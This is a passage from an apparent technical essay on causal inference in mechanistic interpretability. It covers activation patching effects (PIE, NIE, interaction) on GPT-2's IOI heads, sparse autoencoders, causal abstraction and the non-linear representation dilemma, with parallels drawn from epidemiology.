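Denoising compares the two runs in the top row, and noising compares the two in the bottom row. The resulting effects are the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE), and the difference between them is the mediated interaction (INT):

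PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')

The gap between the clean and corrupted outputs is the sum of the pure indirect effect (PIE), the pure direct effect (PDE) and the interaction (INT). The PDE is Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a'), the change in output when the input changes from a' to a but the component keeps its value under a'. INT measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted input. If INT is zero, noising and denoising give the same answer.

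These names follow the convention of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which goes back to Robins and Greenland. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity labelled PIE above. In the aspirin example, Pearl's indirect effect is the change in recovery if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient the aspirin dose they would have taken if given the drug. This corresponds to denoising. In Pearl's scheme, noising gives the negative of the indirect effect of the reverse change, from clean to corrupted.

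The difference in naming can reverse a conclusion. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein, and the drug and activated protein fight a disease only in combination. The paper gives the indirect effect through the protein as zero, since the activated protein is useless without the drug. Under VanderWeele's convention, the natural indirect effect is the drug's entire benefit, because a patient who took the drug while the protein stayed inactive would not benefit. Anyone comparing papers therefore has to check the formula as well as the name.

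### Backup and joint dependence

Suppose that M is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the rest of the model supplies a second signal, B, which does the same. The outcome can depend on the two signals in different ways:

| How the outcome depends on M and B | Y(a') | Y(a', M(a)) | Y(a, M(a')) | Y(a) | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: Y is 1 if either is 1 (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
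| Joint dependence: Y is 1 only if both are 1 (AND) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate contributions: Y = (M + B)/2 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is enough to change the output of an otherwise corrupted run, while noising tests whether the output of an otherwise clean run depends on that value. If B is a backup for M, a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that M does nothing, because B takes over when M is gone. If the output depends on M and B jointly, a researcher who relied on denoising would conclude the same, because restoring M has no effect while B is still corrupted. The two tests agree only in the last row.

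It is safer to treat the PIE and the NIE as the same component's effect in two settings, with INT as the difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the component, and the NIE as that effect plus an interaction that inflates or deflates it. This makes the PIE sound like the true value and the NIE like a contaminated version, but the PIE depends on the corrupted run as much as the NIE depends on the clean one. If a researcher swaps the labels "clean" and "corrupted" and reverses the sign of the outcome, each effect turns into the other. In medicine the untreated state is a natural baseline, but a network has no untreated state, and a corrupted prompt is often another ordinary sentence.

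### The IOI heads measured both ways

The IOI circuit is a good place to look for interaction because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do, partly by removing groups of them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues generated 1,000 IOI prompts and paired each with a corrupted prompt that used the same template with three new names, none repeated. They then patched every head in both directions. They did not replace activations with averages because no prompt produces the average, so there would be no corrupted run from which to calculate a PIE.

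The table gives the mean effects for some of the heads, in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets.

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
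| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest PIE of any head, but the interaction cancels nearly nine-tenths of it, so ranking heads by noising (NIE), the usual practice, would place it 12th. The four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Keeping the top 26 heads by NIE would include three of those four, but would discard L9H6, one of the three main Name Movers, as harmful.

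Ranking by PIE fails on a different part of the circuit. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. These heads detect a repeated name and pass on its position. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so this mechanism has nothing to operate on, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain. Changing the names adds to the problem, because later heads cannot copy "Mary" from a corrupted sentence that does not contain it, even if patching restores the signal about which position to ignore. Restoring a Name Mover's output can still raise the logit of "Mary", because that output already contains the name.

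Switching from noising to denoising would therefore replace one set of omissions with another. With both numbers, a researcher can distinguish heads that contribute less when the rest of the model has clean input (INT below zero), heads that contribute only when it has clean input (PIE near zero and INT above zero), and heads whose harm is partly offset by the clean context (PIE below zero and INT above zero). These patterns agree well with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned. However, GPT-2 small divides this task unusually neatly among its heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that when a function is spread over many components, the interactions will be mixtures and hard to interpret.

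### When the interaction is small

The size of INT depends on the prompts and the model as well as on the component. Everything after the component is a function Ψ of the residual stream. Moving from the corrupted input to the clean one changes the component's contribution to the stream by δ_M. It also changes the rest of the stream by δ_B, because information can bypass the component, including (for a head) through other heads in the same layer. In the four runs, the stream is therefore at the four corners of a parallelogram:

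z', z' + δ_M, z' + δ_B, z' + δ_M + δ_B

The PIE is the change in Ψ along one side of this parallelogram, and the NIE is the change along the opposite side. If Ψ is affine (a straight-line function, possibly with a constant added), the two changes are equal and INT is zero. If Ψ curves, they can differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that, for a smooth Ψ,

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that INT can be no larger than the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the strongest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. A smooth version of the AND case shows the formula at work. If Y = M × B and both signals go from 0 to 1, the mixed second derivative is 1 and so is INT. If M moves only halfway, INT falls to ½. The researchers saw much the same in GPT-2 small when they shifted the patched activations of six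 heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, since the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

Similar prompts keep both δ_M and δ_B small. To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the heads' mean NIE and mean PIE, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.996 for a subject–verb agreement task, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. On IOI it was 0.919 when they corrupted prompts by swapping the two names, but 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. It was lower still in some larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task about which years come later than a given one. (Such a correlation gives the order of heads with negligible effects as much weight as the order of the top heads, which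 may account for part of the disagreement.)

Closeness may not be the whole explanation for the high values. Swapping the two names in an IOI prompt gives another valid IOI prompt whose right answer is the other name. Exchanging the prompts in a pair changes the sign of the logit difference, so an interaction of −2 in one order becomes +2 in the other. If both orders are equally likely, the mean INT is zero even if the interaction on every pair is large. Pairs of singular and plural sentences could have the same symmetry. A mean near zero is thus weak evidence that a component acts independently, and it would be better to report the spread across pairs as well.

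Prompts that make the two effects agree can also hide parts of the mechanism. Noising with swapped names would rank all four Induction heads outside the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with unrelated names. A swapped-name prompt still repeats a name, so the heads that detect repetition behave much the same in both runs.

Artificial test models have a related weakness. Tracr compiles a short hand-written algorithm into the weights of a transformer, which gives researchers a network with a known mechanism on which to test their circuit-finding methods. It stores each variable of the algorithm in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. The effects of a component and of everything that bypasses it therefore add up, unless a later operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption has changed, for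 instance by comparing two counts. In a public collection of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 in 99 of them. In the other 30, INT was zero for nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method that relies on noising alone can score perfectly on such a benchmark and still misrank heads in a trained model.

### Groups of heads

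Researchers usually go on from scores for single heads to claims about circuits. This adds further interactions, because the effect of ablating two heads together is not generally the sum of their separate effects:

joint effect of A and B = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is the amount by which either head's NIE changes when the other is ablated. Ablating S-Inhibition head L8H6 alone lowers the outcome by 1.214, and ablating Induction head L5H5 alone lowers it by 1.082. Their cross-interaction is −0.503, so ablating both lowers the outcome by about 1.79, rather than by 2.30, the sum of the separate effects. This would be expected if L8H6 depends on information from L5H5, because ablating L5H5 would already remove part of L8H6's effect. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token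 head.

Backup gives a negative INT but a positive cross-interaction because the two measures subtract in opposite orders. INT is the component's effect with the rest of the model on clean input minus its effect with the rest on corrupted input. The cross-interaction is one head's effect with the other ablated minus its effect with the other intact. In the OR case above, ablating either M or B alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

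INT also does not reveal which head backs up which. The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers all have a negative INT, which suggests that they would matter more without the Name Movers. But when the researchers ablated all three Name Movers, the effects of three of these backup heads changed by at most 0.02. Less obvious heads responded most clearly. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). Negative Name Mover L10H7 also switched, from −1.25 to 0.27, which helps to explain why the model performs so well without its main Name Movers. Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by their direct effect on the logits after removing the Name Movers, whereas these figures include every route to the output. The two studies may therefore disagree about which heads are backups partly because they used different estimands.

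Whole circuits interact with the rest of the model too. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating only the circuit caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction between the two groups is the difference between these two effects, −2.52. Faithfulness tests ablate only the heads outside the circuit, so they would measure the 1.44 drop but miss the reversal.

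Similar effects also appear in tasks where nobody had looked for backups. In the task about years, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Ablating the second MLP lowered the model's score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of the two. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so ablating them one at a time understates their combined effect.

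Measuring every such interaction is impossible for all but the smallest circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of their separate NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. For 26 heads, that is about 67 million terms. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes similar growth in studies of people. With only two mediators, the indirect effect through one has eight versions, which differ in how the researcher sets the remaining paths. For a head, the two extreme versions are noising, which leaves everything else clean, and denoising, which leaves everything else corrupted. Patching selected groups together measures some of the versions in between and can also help distinguish rival mechanisms.

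### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue for reporting INT as a finding rather than looking for a better method that removes it from the estimate. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who objected in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to epidemiologists treating INT as a statistical nuisance.

Ikram and VanderWeele contrast two diseases in which the exposure acts entirely through the damage it causes. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect is then entirely mediated interaction, as in the AND case. High doses of radiation cause infertility by permanently damaging the gonads. The damage has its effect whether or not the exposure continues, so this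 is pure mediation. Stopping the exposure after the damage has appeared would help only the reflux patient, but an analysis that reported a single indirect effect would not distinguish the two cases.

Epidemiologists have often found that interaction makes little difference. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of published studies, identified six that allowed for interaction between exposure and mediator. Two of these reported results both with and without it, and the results were similar. *Effect of chiropractic care on low back pain for active-duty military members* tested for interaction, found that it hardly changed the estimates, and left it out of the final models, which made the two versions of the indirect effect equal. Interpretability researchers have less reason to expect this. Every component of a transformer has a route around it, and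 later layers combine the component's output with what bypassed it in nonlinear ways. An early study of gender bias in GPT-2 found that the two effects roughly matched and assumed no interaction, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that its corrupted prompts changed only a single pronoun.

Epidemiologists have also learned that whether two causes interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs* notes that researchers always judge interaction against a chosen effect measure, such as differences or ratios. The same applies to logits and probabilities. Suppose that M and B each add 2 to the logit difference between the right name and a wrong one, starting from 0. They do not interact on that scale, because each adds 2 whether or not the other is present. But the probability of the right name, counting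 only these two names, rises from 50% with neither signal to 88% with one and 98% with both. On the probability scale, M has a PIE of 38 percentage points, a NIE of 10 and an INT of −28, so M looks as if it has a backup. Both scales are valid, but a report of an interaction has to include the metric.

Measuring INT for single heads takes little compute. For one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small, noising each head separately takes 146 runs of the model, two of them unpatched, and adding denoising brings the total to 290. The researcher learns which heads' scores depend on the background run, and so which heads are worth patching in combination.

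Estimating natural direct and indirect effects is controversial in epidemiology, partly because they are cross-world counterfactuals. That objection does not apply to a network, where anyone can carry out all four runs on the same pair of prompts. But Naimi (2014) also reviewed the complaint that the meaning of these effects is ambiguous, and full access to the network does not reduce that ambiguity. Causal inference corrects standard practice in interpretability here, because L9H6 ranks near the bottom on noising alone but near the top on the other half of the calculation.

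## Where the variables come from

A study of schooling and wages starts with variables that already have names and units, such as years in school and dollars per hour. The IOI experiments also started with defined variables, because a transformer's architecture specifies its attention heads. But a head need not correspond to one concept or one step of a computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) reviews evidence that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to span several layers. Researchers therefore have to find their variables among the thousands of numbers that a network computes for each token.

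Measuring effects exactly does not determine which variables to use. Suppose a network computes two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and outputs Y = h₁ + h₂. Patching shows that each has an effect of 1 on Y. A researcher could also describe the same state by the sum, s = h₁ + h₂, and the difference, d = h₁ − h₂. Then Y = s, so s has an effect of 1 and d has none. Both descriptions correctly predict the result of every possible intervention, but the first has two variables that affect Y and the second has one. Neither description shows what the numbers represent, and the sum might track politeness, sentence length, or something we have no word for.

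### Sparse autoencoders

One approach is to let a training procedure propose the variables and to name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a longer list of numbers, f(x), most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The entries of f(x) are called latents. Each has its own direction in activation space (a column of W_dec), and x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant. The function σ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

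‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. S increases with the number or size of the active latents, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this procedure finds a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. A low reconstruction error cannot guarantee uniqueness because, as Joshi and colleagues point out in their position paper, one can mix the latents in any invertible way, undo the mixing in the decoder, and get the same error. The sparsity penalty excludes many such mixtures, but it can also favour combinations over simpler parts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours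 and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Both can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but if S counts active latents, the penalty is 2λ for the first and λ for the second. A large dictionary will therefore tend to contain "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

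To test for completeness, they trained SAEs of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and moved latents from one to another, a procedure they call stitching. If adding a latent from a larger SAE lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something already there. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents by how closely their directions matched the nearest direction in the smaller SAE, and treated a cosine similarity below 0.7 as a sign of new information.

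Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024), an earlier post on the same experiments, gives the same count but puts the share at 35%, probably the source of the commonly quoted "about a third". It also describes the 0.7 similarity cutoff for a close match as somewhat arbitrary. Still, adding all 657 latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. When the researchers compared two dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a close match, so differences between training runs do not explain the result.

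However, larger dictionaries are not just more complete versions of smaller ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were themselves combinations. The second SAE approximated each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. These decompositions explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, but a language model could use them to pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

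A researcher who ablates a latent measures a real effect, but which effect depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In the nine-latent dictionary, ablating "blue square" removes both the colour and the shape, and no single ablation removes blue from every shape. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Treating the latents as the network's own variables assumes that the concepts the network uses are also the ones that describe its activations most sparsely on the training text. A low error cannot confirm this assumption, and neither can a readable label, because automated scores for such labels can be high even on random structure.

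### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down an algorithm with named variables and then looks for those variables in the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to explain what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

In one of their examples, an algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match (B₁ = 1 if they do), whether the last two match (B₂), and whether those two answers agree (C). They build a small network that does the same task. Its first two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If x₁ and x₂ match, both units are zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. So B₁ is 1 exactly when the two units are equal, although neither unit stores B₁ on its own.

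The general definition uses two maps. The map τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In words, changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

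Researchers test this with interchange interventions. Like activation patching, these copy a value from one run into another, but they do it in both the network and the algorithm. In the base input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so C = 0. In the source input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair doesn't match. If B₁ in the base run is replaced with its value from the source run, neither pair counts as matching, so the two answers agree and C becomes 1. Copying the first two hidden units from the source run into the base run should change the network's output in the same way, and in this network it does. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. On a balanced task with two possible outputs, guessing would score about 50%.

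In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which units to swap, and a variable may be spread over many of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method for this called distributed alignment search. It learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activation vector h into new coordinates. Each test then has three steps:

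1. Compute Rh for the base input and for the source input.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
3. Rotate the result back with Rᵀ and run the rest of the network.

Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on swaps not used to train R.

A perfect score shows that the network and the algorithm respond alike to the tested swaps, but it can leave the choice of variables open. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm for the matching task, which stores B₁ and the final answer instead of B₁ and B₂. Anyone who knows B₁ can work out B₂ from the final answer, or the final answer from B₂, so each algorithm is a redescription of the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the more general point that exact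 agreement under intervention does not show where in the network each variable is. To establish that, the researcher must also require each variable to have its own separate block of units.

### How flexible the map may be

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, provided that five conditions hold:

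- The possible inputs are countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network's units can be grouped to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a different hidden state. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore identify the input from the hidden state, and can send each swapped state to a hidden state that gives the algorithm's output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The conditions are fairly weak. The second, for example, almost always holds for transformers with random weights if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle, because some models cannot give certain tokens the highest probability,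 but this seems to be rare in practice.

The researchers then trained such maps, first on a small network that does a version of the matching task with vectors in place of 0s and 1s. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network keeps the two intermediate answers in earlier layers. With flexible non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the answers are kept. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% even before the network was trained. For one algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the rest in one step, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small for this algorithm, since the hidden states seem to contain the information.

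The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose one internal variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The two smallest models never learn the task, and the largest starts to learn it only around training step 3,000. With a flexible enough map, all the models matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps while their weights were still random. These models fail the theorem's fifth condition, so in practice a match is possible even where the proof does not apply. With rotations, IIA was nearly perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it roughly followed that model's accuracy during training.

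One reply is that the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that a researcher could learn one that works on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some support for this, since IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. But their maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. The test set has to differ from the training set in a way that matters for the algorithm, which in this case should work for any pair of names.

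Philosophers met a similar difficulty decades ago. An early proposal was that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Critics objected that such mappings are so easy to find that implementation becomes trivial. Geiger and colleagues also require the mapping to preserve the results of interventions, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues show that this stricter condition is still too weak without limits on the mapping. Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of acceptable mappings as unsettled, and argue that the best way to approach it is through generalisation and prediction.

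Another reply is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces of activation space. A lot of evidence supports it, but there is also evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly, and a linear method would miss those. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own task accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

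*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how even a linear map can find a variable that the network does not use. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. In a hypothetical language model, an added neuron is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman" but has no outgoing connections. A separate direction controls the verb, with a value of −0.5 for both subjects, and any value above zero produces "are". An alignment map can pick out the direction halfway between the neuron and the verb direction, at 45° to each. Replacing the value along this halfway direction in a run on "the man" with its value from "the woman" adds 1 to both. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model writes "are".

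The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, although the new neuron cannot affect anything. The map combines a direction that only distinguishes the inputs with one that only steers the output. (Subspace patching can produce a related illusion, in which the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs.) In this example, patching the neuron alone would expose the mistake, because the verb would not change. In a trained model, the researcher would first have to separate the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such combinations in pretrained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

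### Recovering concepts from variation in the data

Causal representation learning asks under what assumptions the data leave only one acceptable set of variables. It supposes that unobserved concepts, c, produce the texts or images that a researcher observes, and tries to recover c up to permutation and scaling. This means that the recovered variables are

ĉ = PDc

where D rescales each concept and P changes their order. Neither matters much, just as it doesn't matter whether one measures temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or lists it before or after humidity. What the formula excludes is mixing, such as a first variable that is half temperature and half humidity.

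Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply this to language models. They assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, and they train on differences between pairs of texts. One of their pairs is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object are the same in both, so they cancel when one subtracts the activations, and only three concepts remain. The autoencoder reconstructs each difference from as few changes as possible. Formally, with δ for the difference in activations, r for the encoder and q for the decoder, it solves

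minimise E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₀ ≤ β

where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. (In practice, the researchers limit the sum of the absolute values, which is easier to optimise.)

The proof first shows that a perfect reconstruction recovers the changes up to some invertible linear mixture, provided that the varying concepts have linearly independent directions and their changes across the pairs cover every dimension. It then uses sparsity to remove the mixture. Suppose only sentiment changes in a pair, so the true change in (sentiment, formality) is (1, 0). If the autoencoder used the sum and difference of sentiment and formality as its variables instead, the same change would be (1, 1), which has two non-zero entries instead of one. Averaged over sufficiently varied pairs, the changes have more non-zero entries under any mixture than under the true concepts.

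The condition on variety is the most important. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together include changes in all the others. The earlier case fails this condition because sentiment and topic always change together. Every pair then has two non-zero entries under the true description and under almost any mixture of the two concepts, so sparsity does not favor the true description. The condition does not require pairs that differ in only one concept. It can hold even if all but one of the varying concepts change in every pair, as long as a different one stays fixed each time.

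Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared their method with an existing SAE and with linear probes trained on labels, using activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The scores are correlations between the recovered variables and the labelled concepts, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Existing SAE | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
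| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is largest in the second row, where the researchers built the pairs so that one of two correlated concepts changed without the other. On refusal, where nobody can guarantee such variation, the method does about as well as the SAE and much worse than a probe trained on labels. The theory also assumes the researcher knows how many concepts vary, which is unrealistic for ordinary text. When the autoencoder had more latents than varying concepts, the correlations fell considerably, but steering with the recovered directions became more accurate. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues do not claim their method is better than SAEs in general. Its main benefit is that the conditions for success are explicit,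 so a researcher can check whether a set of pairs contains the variation the method needs.

### Construct validity

Social scientists also study quantities that have no ready-made measure, such as self-esteem, trust and intelligence. They construct a questionnaire or test and then have to show that its score reflects the concept. A score that does so has construct validity, which randomisation does not provide. A randomised trial can show that a course raises scores on a self-esteem questionnaire, but the scores may have risen mainly because the course taught people which answers sound confident, without raising their self-esteem.

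Interpretability researchers are in the same position when they choose a direction to represent honesty. Instrumental variables and natural experiments cannot show whether "honesty" is the right name for it, so psychologists' methods for checking their measures are more useful here. Psychologists test whether different measures of the same concept agree (convergent validity) and whether a measure is unrelated to concepts it should be distinct from (discriminant validity).

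Researchers can judge what a latent represents by the kind of text that activates it or by how the output changes when they add its direction to the activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that these two measures can disagree. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, they studied a latent whose most activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding the latent's direction at a high strength eliminated the disclaimers instead of increasing them. At half that strength, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, steering a similar latent replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text remained coherent. Earlier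 work that they review also found that latents that score well on what activates them rarely score well on their effect on the output.

Their next experiment, which bears on discriminant validity, used three latents in the Qwen model with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three produced sentences with placeholders instead of content words. The latents contribute jointly to such ordinary writing, which their labels don't indicate and testing them one at a time would not have revealed.

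With full access to the network, a researcher can run these checks more strictly than a psychologist could. The researcher can change one concept in the text and see whether the proposed variable changes, change other concepts and see whether it stays the same, and then change the variable and see whether the output changes in the way expected for that concept. In the example with gender and verbs, the combined direction would fail the second check if the texts included plural subjects, because its value would also change with grammatical number. The checks still depend on someone choosing texts in which the concepts vary separately, which causal representation learning also requires.

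They also depend on the network having a variable that matches the concept. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do clock-face addition using a Fourier transform, whereas a person would add and wrap around. A researcher who looked only for the steps a person would take could correctly reject every candidate and still not learn how the network does the task.

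## Whether an edit to the network is a meaningful intervention

After researchers choose a variable, they must decide how to change it, and that choice can alter what the measured effect means. In epidemiology, for example, many observational studies have estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality, but Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected in *Does obesity shorten life?* that these studies do not specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI) they compare. Someone's BMI can fall from 30 to 25 through diet, exercise, surgery or a wasting illness. Suppose that among 1,000 obese people, an exercise programme would prevent 20 deaths over ten years, a diet would prevent 10, and an illness that caused the same weight loss would add 200. The effect of lowering BMI on mortality would then depend on how these people lost the weight.

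This breaks the consistency assumption, because the potential outcome at a BMI of 25 has no single value if survival depends on how the person reached 25. Records rarely show how each person reached their weight, so comparing heavier and lighter people averages over an unknown mixture of routes. Adjusting for confounders does not help, because the question is ambiguous.

Some epidemiologists find the requirement too strict. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that it would stop researchers from treating obesity, high blood pressure or a BRCA mutation as a cause, though epidemiologists have long studied such causes successfully. Defenders answered that an intervention must be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) responded in *Authors’ Reply to* that the approach leaves the notion of an intervention unclear. *Causal models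 and causal modelling in obesity* relays a more practical suggestion from Yanovski and colleagues, which is to randomly assign people to programmes that reduce weight through different mechanisms. If health improves by a similar amount under all of them, it becomes more plausible that the weight loss itself is responsible.

### Values the network would not produce

An edit to a network easily meets the strict requirement, but a researcher's description of the edit can still be ambiguous. "Removing a head's contribution", like "losing weight", can mean several different interventions. A researcher can replace the contribution with zeros, an average or its value from another prompt, and the measured effect can depend on the choice. The replacements also differ in whether the network could ever reach the resulting state.

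Zero is an ordinary value for a sparse autoencoder latent because the latent is inactive on most tokens. An attention head's output is exactly zero only if the parts of its weighted mixture happen to cancel. An average can be just as unnatural. If a head writes +1 when the first name is the right answer and −1 when the second is, its average is 0, which it never writes. The network does produce a value taken from another prompt, but that value may never have occurred together with the other activations in the run.

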